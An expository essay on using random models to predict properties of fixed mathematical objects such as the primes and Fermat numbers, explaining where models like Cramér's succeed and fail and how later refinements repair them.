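# When heuristic probabilistic reasoning about deterministic objects goes wrong

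## What it means to treat a fixed object as random

Heuristic probabilistic reasoning about deterministic objects means predicting the properties of something fixed, such as the sequence of primes, by pretending that chance produced it. Number theorists use it to guess how many primes of a given form exist when they cannot prove the answer. Cryptographers use it to argue that a hash function (a fixed, public procedure that turns data of any length into a short, random-looking string) has no exploitable pattern. Some AI researchers hope to use it to estimate how often a neural network will fail, working from the numerical weights that determine what the network does. The guesses are often very good but occasionally badly wrong.

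### Probabilities for settled facts

The number 4,294,967,297 is either prime or not, and repeating an experiment will not change that, so it is not obvious what it could mean to give a probability that it is prime. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, answers the general worry with the example of a tossed coin hidden under a hand. The coin already shows heads or tails, yet an onlooker can sensibly give heads a probability of 1/2, even if the person who tossed it has peeked. The number is a stranger case because the onlooker already has all the information needed to settle the question and just hasn't done the arithmetic.

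The probability can be read as a share among similar objects. In *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*, Franklin (2020) gives the example of a drug that cures 89% of patients with a disease. If that is the only relevant evidence, 0.89 is the natural probability that the drug will cure the next patient. For primes, the share comes from the prime number theorem. Near a large number N, about one integer in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of 4,294,967,297 is about 22, so the chance that it is prime is about 4.5%. But the number is odd, and among odd numbers of that size the share is about 9%. Each further fact about the number picks out a smaller class with a different share, until the class contains only the number itself and the share is 0 or 1. Here it is 0, because the number equals 641 × 6,700,417, as Euler found in 1732.

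On the other reading, a probability is the degree of belief of a reasoner with limited computing power. Standard probability theory has no place for such a reasoner. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that anyone whose beliefs respect the basic logical constraints cannot be uncertain about logical facts. An earlier paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all statements of arithmetic and refines them over time. The probabilities behave like market prices: very roughly, no trading strategy that runs in a reasonable time and risks a limited sum can make unlimited profits against them. When a sequence of statements looks patternless, the algorithm learns to predict it from suitable statistical summaries. The two readings then nearly agree, because the reasoner's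 belief settles near the share of true statements among cases it cannot yet tell apart.

On either reading, the probability depends on what someone has noticed so far. Franklin adds that a later proof does not make the earlier probability a mistake. People who had measured many equilateral triangles had good evidence that the next one would have equal angles. The geometrical proof gave them another reason to believe this, but their measurements had still been good evidence.

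### Random models and the presumption of independence

A random model is a probability distribution used in place of one fixed object to predict that object's properties. The best known is Cramér's model of the primes, which puts each integer x into a random set with probability 1/ln x. Erdős and Ulam did something similar for Fermat's last theorem in 1971 by replacing the perfect nth powers with a random set of about the same density.

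Most calculations with such models rest on one rule. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state it for two quantities X and Y, writing E for an expected value: without any information about how X and Y are related, estimate

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y].

Treating two events X and Y as independent means multiplying their probabilities to estimate the chance that both occur. This rule is a default, and it no longer applies once someone finds a connection between X and Y. The mathematician Terence Tao had given essentially the same rule in 2012. He added that if a connection is found, one should treat the events as independent conditional on its known cause.

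Twin primes, which are pairs of primes x and x + 2, show both the rule and its weakness. For x up to N, each of the two numbers is prime with a chance of about 1/ln N, so the rule gives a chance of 1/(ln N)² that both are prime, and about N/(ln N)² pairs in all. The same calculation gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Accounting for evenness raises the estimate for twin primes, because if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. After similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5, 7 and so on, the estimate is about 30% above the original one.

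Christiano and colleagues distinguish chance, which is the scatter the random model allows for, from what they call defeasibility, the possibility that someone will notice a connection that changes the answer completely. A calculated probability measures only chance. The calculation for x and x + 1 wrongly gave a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs.

A heuristic estimate is a number derived from a random model without proof, which further argument may revise. Monte Carlo sampling, by contrast, estimates an average by running randomly drawn inputs and averaging the results. Someone who counts many twin primes and expects more is generalising from instances, whereas the calculation above uses no instances. It gives a reason why twin primes should keep appearing unless the primes have some further structure, meaning a regularity that the model leaves out and that changes the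 answer. This difference is why Christiano's group, the Alignment Research Center, became interested in heuristic estimates. *ARC paper* (Jenner, 2022) describes two hopes for AI: estimating the probability of failures too rare to turn up in samples, and seeing why a model makes its predictions.

Nobody has turned the practice into a formal system comparable to proof. Christiano and colleagues ask for a "heuristic estimator", a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a best guess, and they list six properties it should have. They knew of no program with all six. Their own attempt tracks statistics called cumulants through a calculation, and they judged it inadequate. Neyman's later thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), still found little other work on formalising such estimates. Even a perfect estimator's guess would sometimes become less accurate as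 it learned more. Suppose that A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nothing else is known about them, so the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C both happen to be −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has moved the guess further from it.

### From a sum of probabilities to "finitely many"

Many conjectures about primes say whether some list contains finitely or infinitely many of them. The Borel–Cantelli lemmas in probability theory give similar results for random events. If the probabilities of an endless list of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen, whether or not they are independent. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many happen.

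Mersenne primes, which have the form 2^p − 1 with p itself prime, are a standard case. *Primes Generated by Recurrence Sequences* gives the heuristic argument that there are infinitely many: a number of that size has about a 1/(p ln 2) chance of being prime, and the sum of 1/p over all primes p grows without limit. *An Amazing Prime Heuristic* (2021) notes that the same reasoning predicts infinitely many primes of the form 3^n − 1. But these numbers are all even, so only the first, 2, is prime.

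### The Fermat primes

The Fermat numbers are F_n = 2^(2^n) + 1. The first five, F_0 to F_4, are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537. All five are prime, and Fermat conjectured that the rest were too. Euler factored the next one, F_5 = 4,294,967,297.

How many primes should a random model lead one to expect from F_5 onwards? The logarithm of F_n is almost exactly 2^n ln 2, so the chance that F_n is prime is about 1/(2^n ln 2). For F_5 that is 0.045, and each later number has half the chance of the one before. Since 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/16, the expected number of further Fermat primes is

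(1/16) / ln 2 ≈ 0.09.

The total is finite, so the model predicts finitely many Fermat primes. The probability that at least one more exists can't exceed the expected number of further ones, so under the model it is at most 9%. Hardy and Wright's textbook on number theory gives an argument of this kind, with the caveat that it assumes there is no special reason for a Fermat number to be prime.

One such reason is that Fermat numbers are odd, which alone doubles the estimate to 0.18. Another is that no two of them share a prime factor. A third is a theorem of Lucas that every prime factor of F_n (for n of 2 or more) leaves remainder 1 on division by 2^(n+2). For F_5 that divisor is 128, so the only candidates up to 641 are 129, 257, 385, 513 and 641. Of these only 257 and 641 are prime, and 257 is F_3, so it cannot divide F_5. The first prime left to try is 641, which does divide F_5.

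Very few small primes can divide a Fermat number, which by itself would make Fermat numbers much more likely to be prime, but the primes that can divide one are unusually likely to do so. Dubner and Keller (1995), in *Factors of generalized Fermat numbers*, studied the wider family b^(2^m) + 1 and showed that a prime k·2^n + 1, with k odd, divides some member of the family for about one in every k bases b, however large n is. For 641, which is 5·2^7 + 1, that means one base in five. Boklan and Conway (2016), in *Expect at most one billionth of a new Fermat Prime!*, conclude that the two effects nearly cancel. Assuming some strong conjectures about how primes are distributed, they put the probability that F_n is prime at no more than about 4/2^n.

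Mathematicians have shown that every Fermat number from F_5 to F_32 is composite, so a new Fermat prime would have to be F_33 or later. Adding up 4/2^n from n = 33 gives 1/2^30, slightly less than the billionth in the title. The estimate fell from 0.09 to about a billionth because mathematicians checked those 28 numbers one at a time. The more careful treatment of factors raised the estimate by a factor of less than three, since the crude formula 1/(2^n ln 2), summed over the same range, gives about a third of a billionth. Whether any more Fermat primes exist is still unknown.

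### Three places for an error

An estimate of this kind can fail because its model is wrong. The argument about 3^n − 1 used a distribution in which half of the numbers are odd, although every term of the sequence is even, so more care in the later steps could not have corrected the estimate.

A calculation can be wrong even when the probabilistic model is right. Christiano and colleagues work through a small logical circuit with three input bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model is exact because the question is about random inputs. The output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate values is 1, and each of these is 1 with probability 3/8. Treating them as independent gives a probability of 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or 30/64, that the output is 1. The true probability is 16/64, because the two values depend on a common input. Boklan and Conway mention a similar error in an argument, then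 on Wikipedia, that there are infinitely many Fermat primes. They trace its inflated estimate to a flaw in its conditional probabilities.

Finally, the model and the calculation can both be right about the typical object when the actual object is not typical. Between 10,000 and 10,100 the simple model predicts about one pair of twin primes, or about one and a half with the 30% correction. There are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. A count that high has a chance of around 7%, so it needs no special explanation. The digits of π are a more extreme case. A random infinite sequence of digits has probability zero of being the output of any computer program, but a short program can generate the digits of π. A random model may still predict how often each digit of π occurs, but it must be wrong about some other properties.

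So it is a leap to go from "true with high probability in the random model" to "true of the primes". A post on Lipton's computer science blog, *Goldbach: A Curious Conjecture* (2019), calls this leap "interesting nonsense". Boklan and Conway make it openly and call it the Uniformity Conceit: what holds in almost all cases very probably holds in a particular case, unless there is a good reason why it should not. They need it because the theorem they rely on covers almost all remainders, and Fermat numbers always leave the remainder 1, which could be an exception.

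### Four questions to ask of any case

The properties a random model leaves out can have a small or large effect on its prediction. The model for Fermat numbers is known to leave out that they are odd, that they share no common factors, and that their divisors have a special form. Together, these omissions change the predicted number of primes by a small factor. For 3^n − 1, accounting for every term being even changes the predicted number of primes from infinity to one.

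*How rare is the predicted event?* Boklan and Conway's figure of one billionth measures chance within their model. The chance that they overlooked something is surely larger than that, so the figure should not be used as betting odds. Extremely small probabilities also can't be checked by sampling. Christiano and colleagues point out that telling a probability of 2^-256 from one of 2^-512 would take about 2^256 random trials.

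Fermat conjectured that all Fermat numbers are prime because the first five, F_0 to F_4, are, but F_5 is composite. Mathematicians have now settled every case up to F_32. F_33, which has more than two and a half billion digits, remains open. Beyond it, they have found factors of about 300 scattered Fermat numbers, including F_36, which proves those numbers composite. For all the others from F_33 onward, confidence that they are composite rests only on the probabilistic model.

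It also matters who or what selected the object. In the crude model, the chance that the first five Fermat numbers are all prime is about 0.3%, which looks like strong evidence against the model. Allowing for the fact that Fermat numbers are all odd raises the chance to about 5%. Fermat numbers also became famous partly because they begin with a run of primes, and a formula without such a run would have attracted less attention. Nobody designed them to defeat a probabilistic estimate, but some objects are designed to do that, and some arguments are chosen to do it. Christiano and colleagues warn that a person who looks for valid but misleading arguments will usually find some.

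## Cramér's model of the primes and where it fails

Cramér's model describes all the primes, so we can compare its predictions with billions of known cases, whereas the random model of the Fermat numbers describes a sparse sequence with only five known primes. Mathematicians have also proved much about what Cramér's model predicts, which of those predictions are false for the real primes, and how far a better model can remove the errors.

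### The model and what it gets right

Gauss estimated from counts of primes that their density near x is about 1/ln x. He split the numbers up to three million into blocks of 100 and tabulated how many blocks held no primes, one prime and so on (Soundararajan 2006). In the 1930s Harald Cramér turned this density into a random model of the primes, which puts each whole number n from 3 upwards into a random set independently, with probability 1/ln n. A number near a million has a 7.2% chance of being included, and a number near 10^18 has a 2.4% chance.

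Theorems about this random set are much easier to prove than theorems about the primes, and each one suggests a conjecture about the primes. The expected number of members up to x is the sum of 1/ln n over all n up to x. *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2023) notes that, with probability 1, the actual count differs from this sum by little more than √x. The same statement about the primes is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so the model is right here if that hypothesis is true.

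The model also predicts how much gaps vary. Near x the average gap between members is ln x, and the share of gaps at least λ times the average is e^(−λ). So 37% of gaps are longer than average, and 0.7% are more than five times the average. *Large gaps in sets of primes and other sequences I* (Ford, 2018) plots the gaps between actual primes up to 4 × 10^18, which fall off in roughly this way. Gallagher showed in 1976 that a conjecture of Hardy and Littlewood about patterns of primes implies this law for the primes. Nobody has proved the law outright, as *The Poisson Tail Conjecture for primes in short intervals* (2026) notes.

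Cramér was most interested in the largest gap. The chance that g numbers in a row near x all stay out of the set is (1 − 1/ln x)^g, or about e^(−g/ln x). There are about x places below x where such a run could start, so the expected number of empty runs of length g is about

x · e^(−g/ln x).

This equals 1 when g = (ln x)². By the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, with probability 1, runs even 1% longer than that happen only finitely often and runs 1% shorter happen infinitely often, so the record gaps in the random set are about (ln x)² long. Near 10^18, where the average gap is 41, the record is about 1,700. Cramér proved the result in 1936 and added that for the ordinary primes "some similar relation may hold".

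### Twin primes and the Hardy–Littlewood correction

Cramér's model predicts about 2.59 million pairs of primes n and n + 1 below a billion, and about the same number of twin primes n and n + 2. In fact, 2 and 3 are the only consecutive primes that differ by 1, because one of any two consecutive integers is even and 2 is the only even prime. This is a local obstruction, a restriction that shows up in remainders after division by some fixed number, here 2.

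Divisibility by small primes changes the expected number of twin primes without ruling them out, and the size of the change is easy to calculate. Pintz (2007), in *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes*, calculates it one prime at a time, following Pólya. For each prime p, he compares how often p divides neither n nor n + 2 with how often this would happen if divisibility by p were independent for the two numbers.

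For p = 2 the true share is twice what independence gives, because n and n + 2 are odd together. For p = 3 the error goes the other way. To keep both numbers free of the factor 3, n must not leave remainder 0 or remainder 1, so only a third of all n will do, whereas independence gives 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The correction is 3/4. For any larger p there are likewise two forbidden remainders out of p, and the correction is

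(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)² = 1 − 1/(p − 1)².

| Prime p | True share of n with neither number divisible by p | Share under independence | Correction | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 16/25 | 15/16 | 1.406 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 36/49 | 35/36 | 1.367 |
| 11 | 9/11 | 100/121 | 99/100 | 1.354 |
| 13 | 11/13 | 144/169 | 143/144 | 1.344 |

The corrections approach 1 quickly, and their product over all primes is about 1.3203. Cramér's model predicts 2,594,294 twin prime pairs below a billion, about a quarter fewer than the true count of 3,424,506. Multiplying the prediction by this product gives 3,425,308, which is too high by 802, or 0.02%.

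The same recipe works for any pattern. For n and n + 6, the prime 3 rules out one remainder instead of two, so its correction is 3/2 instead of 3/4, and such pairs should be twice as common as twin primes. For n, n + 2 and n + 4, one of the three is always a multiple of 3, so the correction is 0 and the only such triple of primes is 3, 5, 7. Hardy and Littlewood conjectured the general formula in the 1920s.

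This is still a heuristic estimate. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, so, as Pintz remarks, nobody can disprove even the uncorrected formula. The closest proved result is that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. The best bound on that distance was 246 from 2014 until the summer of 2026. *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote at Romyar Sharifi's prompting, had lowered it to 182 by early September. There are good reasons to believe in the factor 1.3203, because the counts support it and Hardy and Littlewood derived it quite differently, by analysing sums of waves.

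Hardy and Littlewood distrusted the probabilistic route. "Probability is not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics", they wrote. Banks and colleagues retell their specific objection. A number n is prime if no prime up to √n divides it. If divisibility by different primes is treated as independent, multiplying the factors 1 − 1/p for all p up to √n gives a density of 2e^(−γ)/ln n, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. That comes to 1.123/ln n, or 12% more primes than there are. But n is also prime if no smaller prime divides it, and multiplying over all primes below n gives half that density, which is too low.

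This happens because divisibility by different primes is independent only when the primes are small. Among any 30 consecutive numbers, every combination of remainders on division by 2, 3 and 5 occurs exactly once, so divisibility by one of these primes gives no information about divisibility by the others. For the primes up to √n, the corresponding stretch is as long as their product, which is vastly larger than n. The numbers up to n are a tiny piece of that stretch and come from its very beginning, which is unusual.

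### Maier's theorem on short intervals

For half a century most number theorists thought that the model's neglect of divisibility by small primes mattered only for close patterns such as twin primes. According to Pintz, they expected Cramér's model to be right about how many primes an interval contains, provided the interval was not too short. This was reasonable, because an interval with thousands of numbers contains all remainders on division by 2, 3 and 5 in nearly equal proportion, so the effects of divisibility by these primes ought to average out.

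In Cramér's model, intervals of length (ln x)³ near x contain (ln x)² members on average, with a standard deviation of about ln x. A surplus of 1% is 0.01 · ln x standard deviations, which has probability roughly e^(−(0.01 · ln x)²/2). For large x this falls much faster than 1/x, so the probabilities have a finite sum and, with probability 1, only finitely many such intervals have a 1% surplus. The same holds for any fixed percentage, and for intervals of length (ln x)^λ whenever λ is more than 2.

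In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that the real primes behave differently. Freiberg (2026), in *A tyro's approach to the tilted sieve*, gives the theorem in this form. For every fixed λ > 1 there is a positive number η such that, for arbitrarily large x, the interval from x to x + (ln x)^λ contains fewer than

(1 − η)(ln x)^(λ−1)

primes, and for other arbitrarily large x it contains more than (1 + η)(ln x)^(λ−1). For λ up to 2 this does not conflict with Cramér's model, which allows large fluctuations in such short intervals. For λ above 2 the conflict is outright.

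The mechanism depends on where an interval starts. For a cutoff z, let P be the product of all primes up to z, and call a number a survivor if no prime up to z divides it. Every prime above z is a survivor. If an interval starts just after a multiple mP, then mP + j is a survivor exactly when j is, because every prime up to z divides P. The interval therefore has the same arrangement of survivors as the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, including the unusual beginning that spoiled the calculation with √n.

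With z = 1000, about 8.1% of all numbers are survivors, so a stretch of a million numbers should contain about 81,000 of them. But the survivors between 1 and 1,000,000 are just the number 1 and the primes above 1000, because every composite number below 1000² has a prime factor below 1000. There are 78,331 of these survivors, about 3% fewer than expected. As z grows, the shortfall between 1 and z² rises towards 11%. This is the Hardy–Littlewood discrepancy again, since 1/1.123 is about 0.89.

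The error depends on the length of the interval. In 1937 Buchstab showed that in the first z^u numbers, the count of survivors divided by the expected count approaches a function of u. In the scaling that Pintz uses, this function equals e^γ/u between u = 1 and u = 2, where it drops from 1.78 to 0.89. It then climbs to about 1.01 near u = 2.76 and continues to oscillate around 1, with rapidly shrinking swings. In every stretch of u of length 1, it takes values both above and below 1. To get an interval of length (ln x)^λ with too many or too few survivors, it is therefore enough to choose z so that the length equals z^u for a suitable u.

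A surplus of survivors does not by itself prove a surplus of primes, and nobody can estimate the number of primes in one particular interval this short. Maier therefore considered many intervals at once. He put the interval after P in the first row of a table, the interval after 2P in the second row, and so on. Column j contains P + j, 2P + j, 3P + j and so on, which form an arithmetic progression. If j has a small factor, so does every number in the column, and the column contains no primes. If j is a survivor, theorems about primes in progressions give the number of primes in the column, which is about the same for every such column. The number of primes in the whole table is therefore too large or too small by the same percentage as the number of surviving columns, so at least one row must be off by at least that percentage.

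Pintz shows that mathematicians in the 1930s already had the tools for a version of this proof. They knew that Cramér's model ignored small primes, and Buchstab's result appeared a year after Cramér's paper. Putting the small primes into the model and asking about short intervals would have led them straight to Maier's effect. They knew about the omission but misjudged which questions it could affect. Friedlander, Granville and others later used Maier's 1985 idea to show that primes are unevenly distributed among arithmetic progressions with a very large common difference, which also contradicts the model.

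Sampling intervals at random would have been very unlikely to expose the error. Selberg proved, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that almost all intervals much longer than (ln x)² contain close to the expected number of primes, and the exceptions are extremely sparse. In the example with z = 1000, the suitable starting points are multiples of a number with more than 400 digits. A model can therefore be right about nearly every interval but wrong about the most extreme ones, which are often the ones people want to predict.

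### Pintz's contradiction

Primes fluctuate more in Maier's intervals than Cramér's model predicts, but less over long ranges. *Primes in Short Intervals* (Montgomery and Soundararajan, 2004) studies intervals of length H among the numbers up to N, counting each prime p with weight ln p. Cramér's model gives this count a variance of about H ln N, but the paper presents evidence that the variance is about H ln(N/H). This is half the model's value when H is √N, and a smaller fraction of it for longer intervals.

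Pintz tested the model on the whole interval up to x. If each member n of Cramér's random set is counted with weight ln n, the expected contribution of each integer n is 1 and its variance is ln n − 1. The choices are independent, so the variances add, and the total up to x has a variance of about x ln x. The error should therefore typically be about √(x ln x). For the real primes, however, the Riemann hypothesis implies that the mean square of the error is at most a constant times x, so the typical error is no more than about √x. The model overstates it by a factor of √(ln x), which grows slowly but without limit. Cramér himself proved this conditional theorem in 1920, which is why Pintz's paper is titled "Cramér vs. Cramér". The Riemann hypothesis remains unproved, but if it is false, the error for the real primes is sometimes much larger than the model predicts, so the model fails either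 way.

Without weights, Cramér's model gives the number of primes below 10^18 a standard deviation of about 155 million, but the true number differs from the smooth estimate by about 22 million.

Pintz proved that no better choice of probabilities can fix this as long as numbers are still included independently. He considered every model that starts with a set of candidates between x/2 and x, containing all the real primes in that range, and includes each candidate n in the random set independently with probability A/ln n. The constant A is chosen so that the expected size of the random set matches the number of primes in the range. In Cramér's model, every number in the range is a candidate. Removing multiples of 2, then of 3, and so on gives smaller candidate sets.

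A candidate selected with probability q contributes variance q(1 − q). The probabilities add up to about the number of primes, roughly x/ln x, so the total variance is about x/ln x multiplied by 1 − q. To match the real primes, this must fall to about x/(ln x)², so 1 − q can be no larger than about 1/ln x and nearly every candidate is selected. The candidates must then be almost exactly the primes, with at most about x/(ln x)² others among them. A model with independent choices can therefore reproduce the evenness of the primes only if the list of primes is in effect built into it beforehand.

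Pintz regards this failure as numerically much less serious than Maier's discovery. It is nevertheless more fundamental, because it concerns ordinary ranges rather than a few carefully aligned intervals, and no extra information about small primes removes it. A calculation can use exactly the right probability for every number and still get the scatter of the total wrong, because the scatter depends on how the numbers are related to one another.

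### Granville's repair

Andrew Granville published the standard repair of the first two faults in 1995. It follows Tao's rule of assuming independence only after conditioning on the known causes of dependence, which here are the small primes. For numbers near x, Granville chooses a cutoff T slightly smaller than ln x, discards every number with a prime factor up to T, and raises the probability for the rest so that the overall density remains 1/ln x. If T were 10, the numbers not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 would make up 8/35 of the total, and the model would include each such n with probability (35/8)/ln n. *A note on the Cramér-Granville model* (2025) sets the cutoff at ln n / ln ln ln n, which gives a single model for all n.

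Granville's random set contains no two consecutive integers beyond the smallest numbers, and it has the number of twins that the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture predicts. Banks and colleagues note that it also shows Maier's irregularities. Similar models have practical uses. *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) starts with Cramér's model to estimate how many primes a short interval can contain, identifies the model's failure to account for divisibility by small primes as the flaw, and bases its predictions on a modified model by Granville and Lumley.

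The new model also changes Cramér's forecast for record gaps. Consider intervals of length y = c(ln x)² that start at multiples of Q, the product of the primes up to T. Since T is close to ln x, the length y is about T² and the intervals contain only about y/ln y candidates, against 1.123 · y/ln y in a typical interval. Each candidate gets in with probability about e^γ ln T / ln x, and ln y is about 2 ln T. Putting these together, the chance that all the candidates stay out is about

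e^(−c(e^γ/2) ln x) = x^(−c·e^γ/2).

Because Q is smaller than any fixed power of x, there are nearly x multiples of Q on this scale. Empty intervals should therefore keep occurring as long as c·e^γ/2 is less than 1, or c is less than 2e^(−γ) ≈ 1.1229. So Granville's model predicts record gaps of at least about 1.123(ln x)². Cramér's figure was too low because his model has no intervals with an unusual shortage of candidates.

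### The random sieve of Banks, Ford and Tao

Granville's model removes the multiples of small primes but still treats the remaining candidates as independent. In the model of Banks and colleagues, the random choices are made for primes rather than for individual numbers. For each prime p, one of the p possible remainders is chosen at random. A number n belongs to the random set if, for every prime p up to about n^0.56, dividing n by p does not leave the chosen remainder. The sieve of Eratosthenes works in the same way, with the remainder 0 for every prime and a cutoff of √n. With random remainders, a cutoff of √n would leave 12% too many numbers, as Hardy and Littlewood found. Pólya had suggested the exponent e^(−γ), about 0.56, because it gives the correct density of 1/ln n.

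In this model, if two numbers differ by a multiple of p, then p deletes both or neither. This dependence makes the model much harder to analyse, but the model reproduces the Hardy–Littlewood formula more accurately. The errors for twins and other fixed patterns are of the order of √x, as number theorists conjecture for the real primes. The errors in Granville's model are bigger because it leaves out the effect of primes above ln x. It is less clear whether the random sieve also avoids Pintz's objection. Banks and colleagues prove an upper bound of order x/ln x for the variance of the total count, which is the same order as in Cramér's model, but the true variance could be smaller.

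For record gaps, the two newer models give the same range. The lower end is Granville's 1.123(ln x)². The upper end depends on a question that involves no randomness, which is how few numbers can remain in an interval of length y after we choose one remainder for each prime up to about √y and delete the numbers that leave it. Choosing 0 every time leaves about y/ln y numbers. Many number theorists believe that no choice leaves substantially fewer, and in that case the prediction for the largest gap is exactly 1.123(ln x)². The proven lower bound is much smaller, about 4y ln ln y/(ln y)². If some choice came close to that bound, the largest gap could exceed 1.123(ln x)² by a factor of up to about ln ln x/(2 ln ln ln x), which tends to infinity. Banks and colleagues pose the open problem of finding even a heuristic reason for the common belief.

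They identified one thing that would refute the belief. If exceptional zeros existed, which are hypothetical irregularities in the distribution of primes among progressions, then some choices of remainders would leave far fewer numbers, and the model's largest gap would outgrow every multiple of (ln x)². The generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved in November 2026, rules out exceptional zeros. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof passed his own computer checks. The proof removes the known threat to the belief but does not establish it.

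### What the record gaps show

Computers have tabulated prime gaps up to 10^18 and beyond. Relative to (ln x)², the largest gap up to 10^18 is the gap of 1,132 after the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371. For that prime, ln x is 35.07, so the gap is 92% of (ln x)². The various formulas give the following values for the same prime.

| Formula for the largest gap | Value at this prime |
|---|---|
| Cramér: (ln x)² | 1,230 |
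| Cadwell: ln x · (ln x − ln ln x) | 1,105 |
| Granville, lower end: 1.123(ln x)² | 1,381 |
| Actual gap | 1,132 |

At first sight this favours Cramér over Granville, and Cadwell over both. Cadwell's formula is Cramér's prediction worked out more carefully. Ford derives it by imagining N darts thrown at random on a line of length x, where the largest gap is about (x/N) ln N. Setting N to the number of primes up to x gives a good approximation to Cadwell's formula. The subtracted term ln ln x eventually becomes negligible next to ln x, but here it is 3.6 against 35, which lowers the prediction by about 10%. That is nearly as large as the 12% difference between Cramér's constant and Granville's. The term would have to fall to 1% of ln x before it stopped interfering with the comparison, which happens only for numbers with about 280 digits.

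Granville's formula has no comparable refinement. Ford gives the form of its next term, which is smaller than the main term by a factor of only ln ln x. In 2018 he listed working out this next term and comparing it with the data as a project. At the record prime, ln ln x is 3.6, so the next term could be as large as the main one. Doubling ln ln x would take a number with more than 500 digits.

The shortage of candidates that produces Granville's constant 1.123 has not yet appeared at this size. The primes up to ln x = 35 are those from 2 to 31. An interval of length 1,230 that starts at a multiple of their product contains 191 numbers with no prime factor up to 31, while an average interval of that length contains 188. The data are therefore what we would expect if Granville were right about very large numbers and Cramér's refined formula happened to be accurate for small ones, but also if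 the constant were really 1. Chance adds further uncertainty, since the largest gap in the dart model varies by about the length of an average gap, which is 35 here. Freiberg likewise concludes that finite data cannot decide between the conjectures.

Proofs are much further from an answer. For the largest gap below x, OpenAI's *Improved long gaps between primes*, from September 2026, gives a lower bound of a constant times

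ln x · (ln ln x)² · ln ln ln ln x / (ln ln ln x)².

GPT-6 Astra found the proof, and OpenAI released a computer-checked version with it. The proof improved on a bound from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had improved on a 2014 result of Ford, Green, Konyagin, Maynard and Tao. All these lower bounds exceed the average gap, ln x, by a factor that grows very slowly, whereas under the conjectures the largest gap exceeds the average by a factor on the order of ln x. For an upper bound, Cramér showed in 1920 that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the largest gap is at most a constant times √x · ln x. At the record prime, √x · ln x is over a billion, while the gap is 1,132.

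Better knowledge of prime patterns would improve only the lower bound on the largest prime gaps. Banks and colleagues prove that if the Hardy–Littlewood formula holds uniformly enough, for long patterns as well as short ones, then gaps of nearly (ln x)² must occur. Ford's 2020 talk, *Prime gaps, probabilistic models, the interval sieve, Hardy-Littlewood conjectures and Siegel zeros*, gives a simple reason why the formula does not rule out much larger gaps. If we delete all the members between y and y + √y from any set that obeys the formula, for a very sparse sequence of values y, the deletions are too few to change the count of any pattern noticeably, but each creates a gap of length √y.

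## Algebraic laws that forbid what chance would allow

Granville repaired Cramér's model by adding the information about small primes that it lacked. This kind of repair cannot fix some failures, in which the random model already accounts for every remainder correctly but an exact algebraic law rules out events the model predicts.

### Cubes and fourth powers

Fermat's last theorem says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. To see how many solutions chance would produce for cubes, fix z. There are about z²/2 pairs x ≤ y below z, and x³ + y³ is a number of roughly the size of z³, so each pair has a chance of order 1/z³ of hitting z³ exactly. Working out the constant gives about 0.29/z expected solutions for each z. The total for z up to N is therefore about

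0.29 · ln N.

The expected number of solutions is 4 for z up to a million and 20 for z up to 10³⁰, and it grows without limit. For exponent n, the expected number for each z is of order z^(2−n), and the sum over all z is finite when n is 4 or more.

Erdős and Ulam (1971), in *Some probabilistic remarks on Fermat's last theorem*, turned this count into a theorem about random sets. With probability 1, a random set as dense as the cubes contains infinitely many solutions of a + b = c, while one as sparse as the fourth powers contains only finitely many. They found the same logarithmic growth for cubes and called this case the most interesting.

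But the actual cubes give no solutions. The proof goes back to Euler, two centuries before the random model, and *On Euler's Hypothetical Proof* (Mačys, 2007) argues that Euler's results were enough for an elementary version. For any number m, the choice x = 1, y = m, z = 1 satisfies the equation up to a multiple of m, so there is no local obstruction, and no test of remainders could have replaced the proof.

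The counting argument fails because it ignores how solutions generate one another. The equation describes an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic curve on which the line through two points with rational coordinates meets the curve in a third such point. On the similar curve x³ + y³ = 9z³, a tangent line at the solution 1³ + 2³ = 9 · 1³ leads to 20³ − 17³ = 9 · 7³, and further lines give infinitely many more solutions. Fermat's cubic has only the trivial solutions, in which one of the numbers is 0, and lines through them give only the same few points. The number of solutions up to N on such a curve grows like (ln N)^(r/2), where r is the number of independent starting solutions, but the counting argument predicts ln N for every r.

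A computer search up to a million that found no solutions would have been only weak evidence against the heuristic. With 4 solutions expected in that range, the chance of finding none is still about 2%.

The same count applied to x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ = w⁴ gives about 0.10 · ln N solutions with w up to N. Euler had conjectured that there are none. A commenter on the forum post *The Goldbach conjecture is probably correct* points out that the probabilistic argument favours solutions here for the same reason that it fails for Fermat's cubes. This time the argument is right. Noam Elkies found infinitely many solutions in 1988, and Roger Frye then found the smallest by what the University of Waterloo's *Related Conjectures* describes as more or less brute force:

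95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

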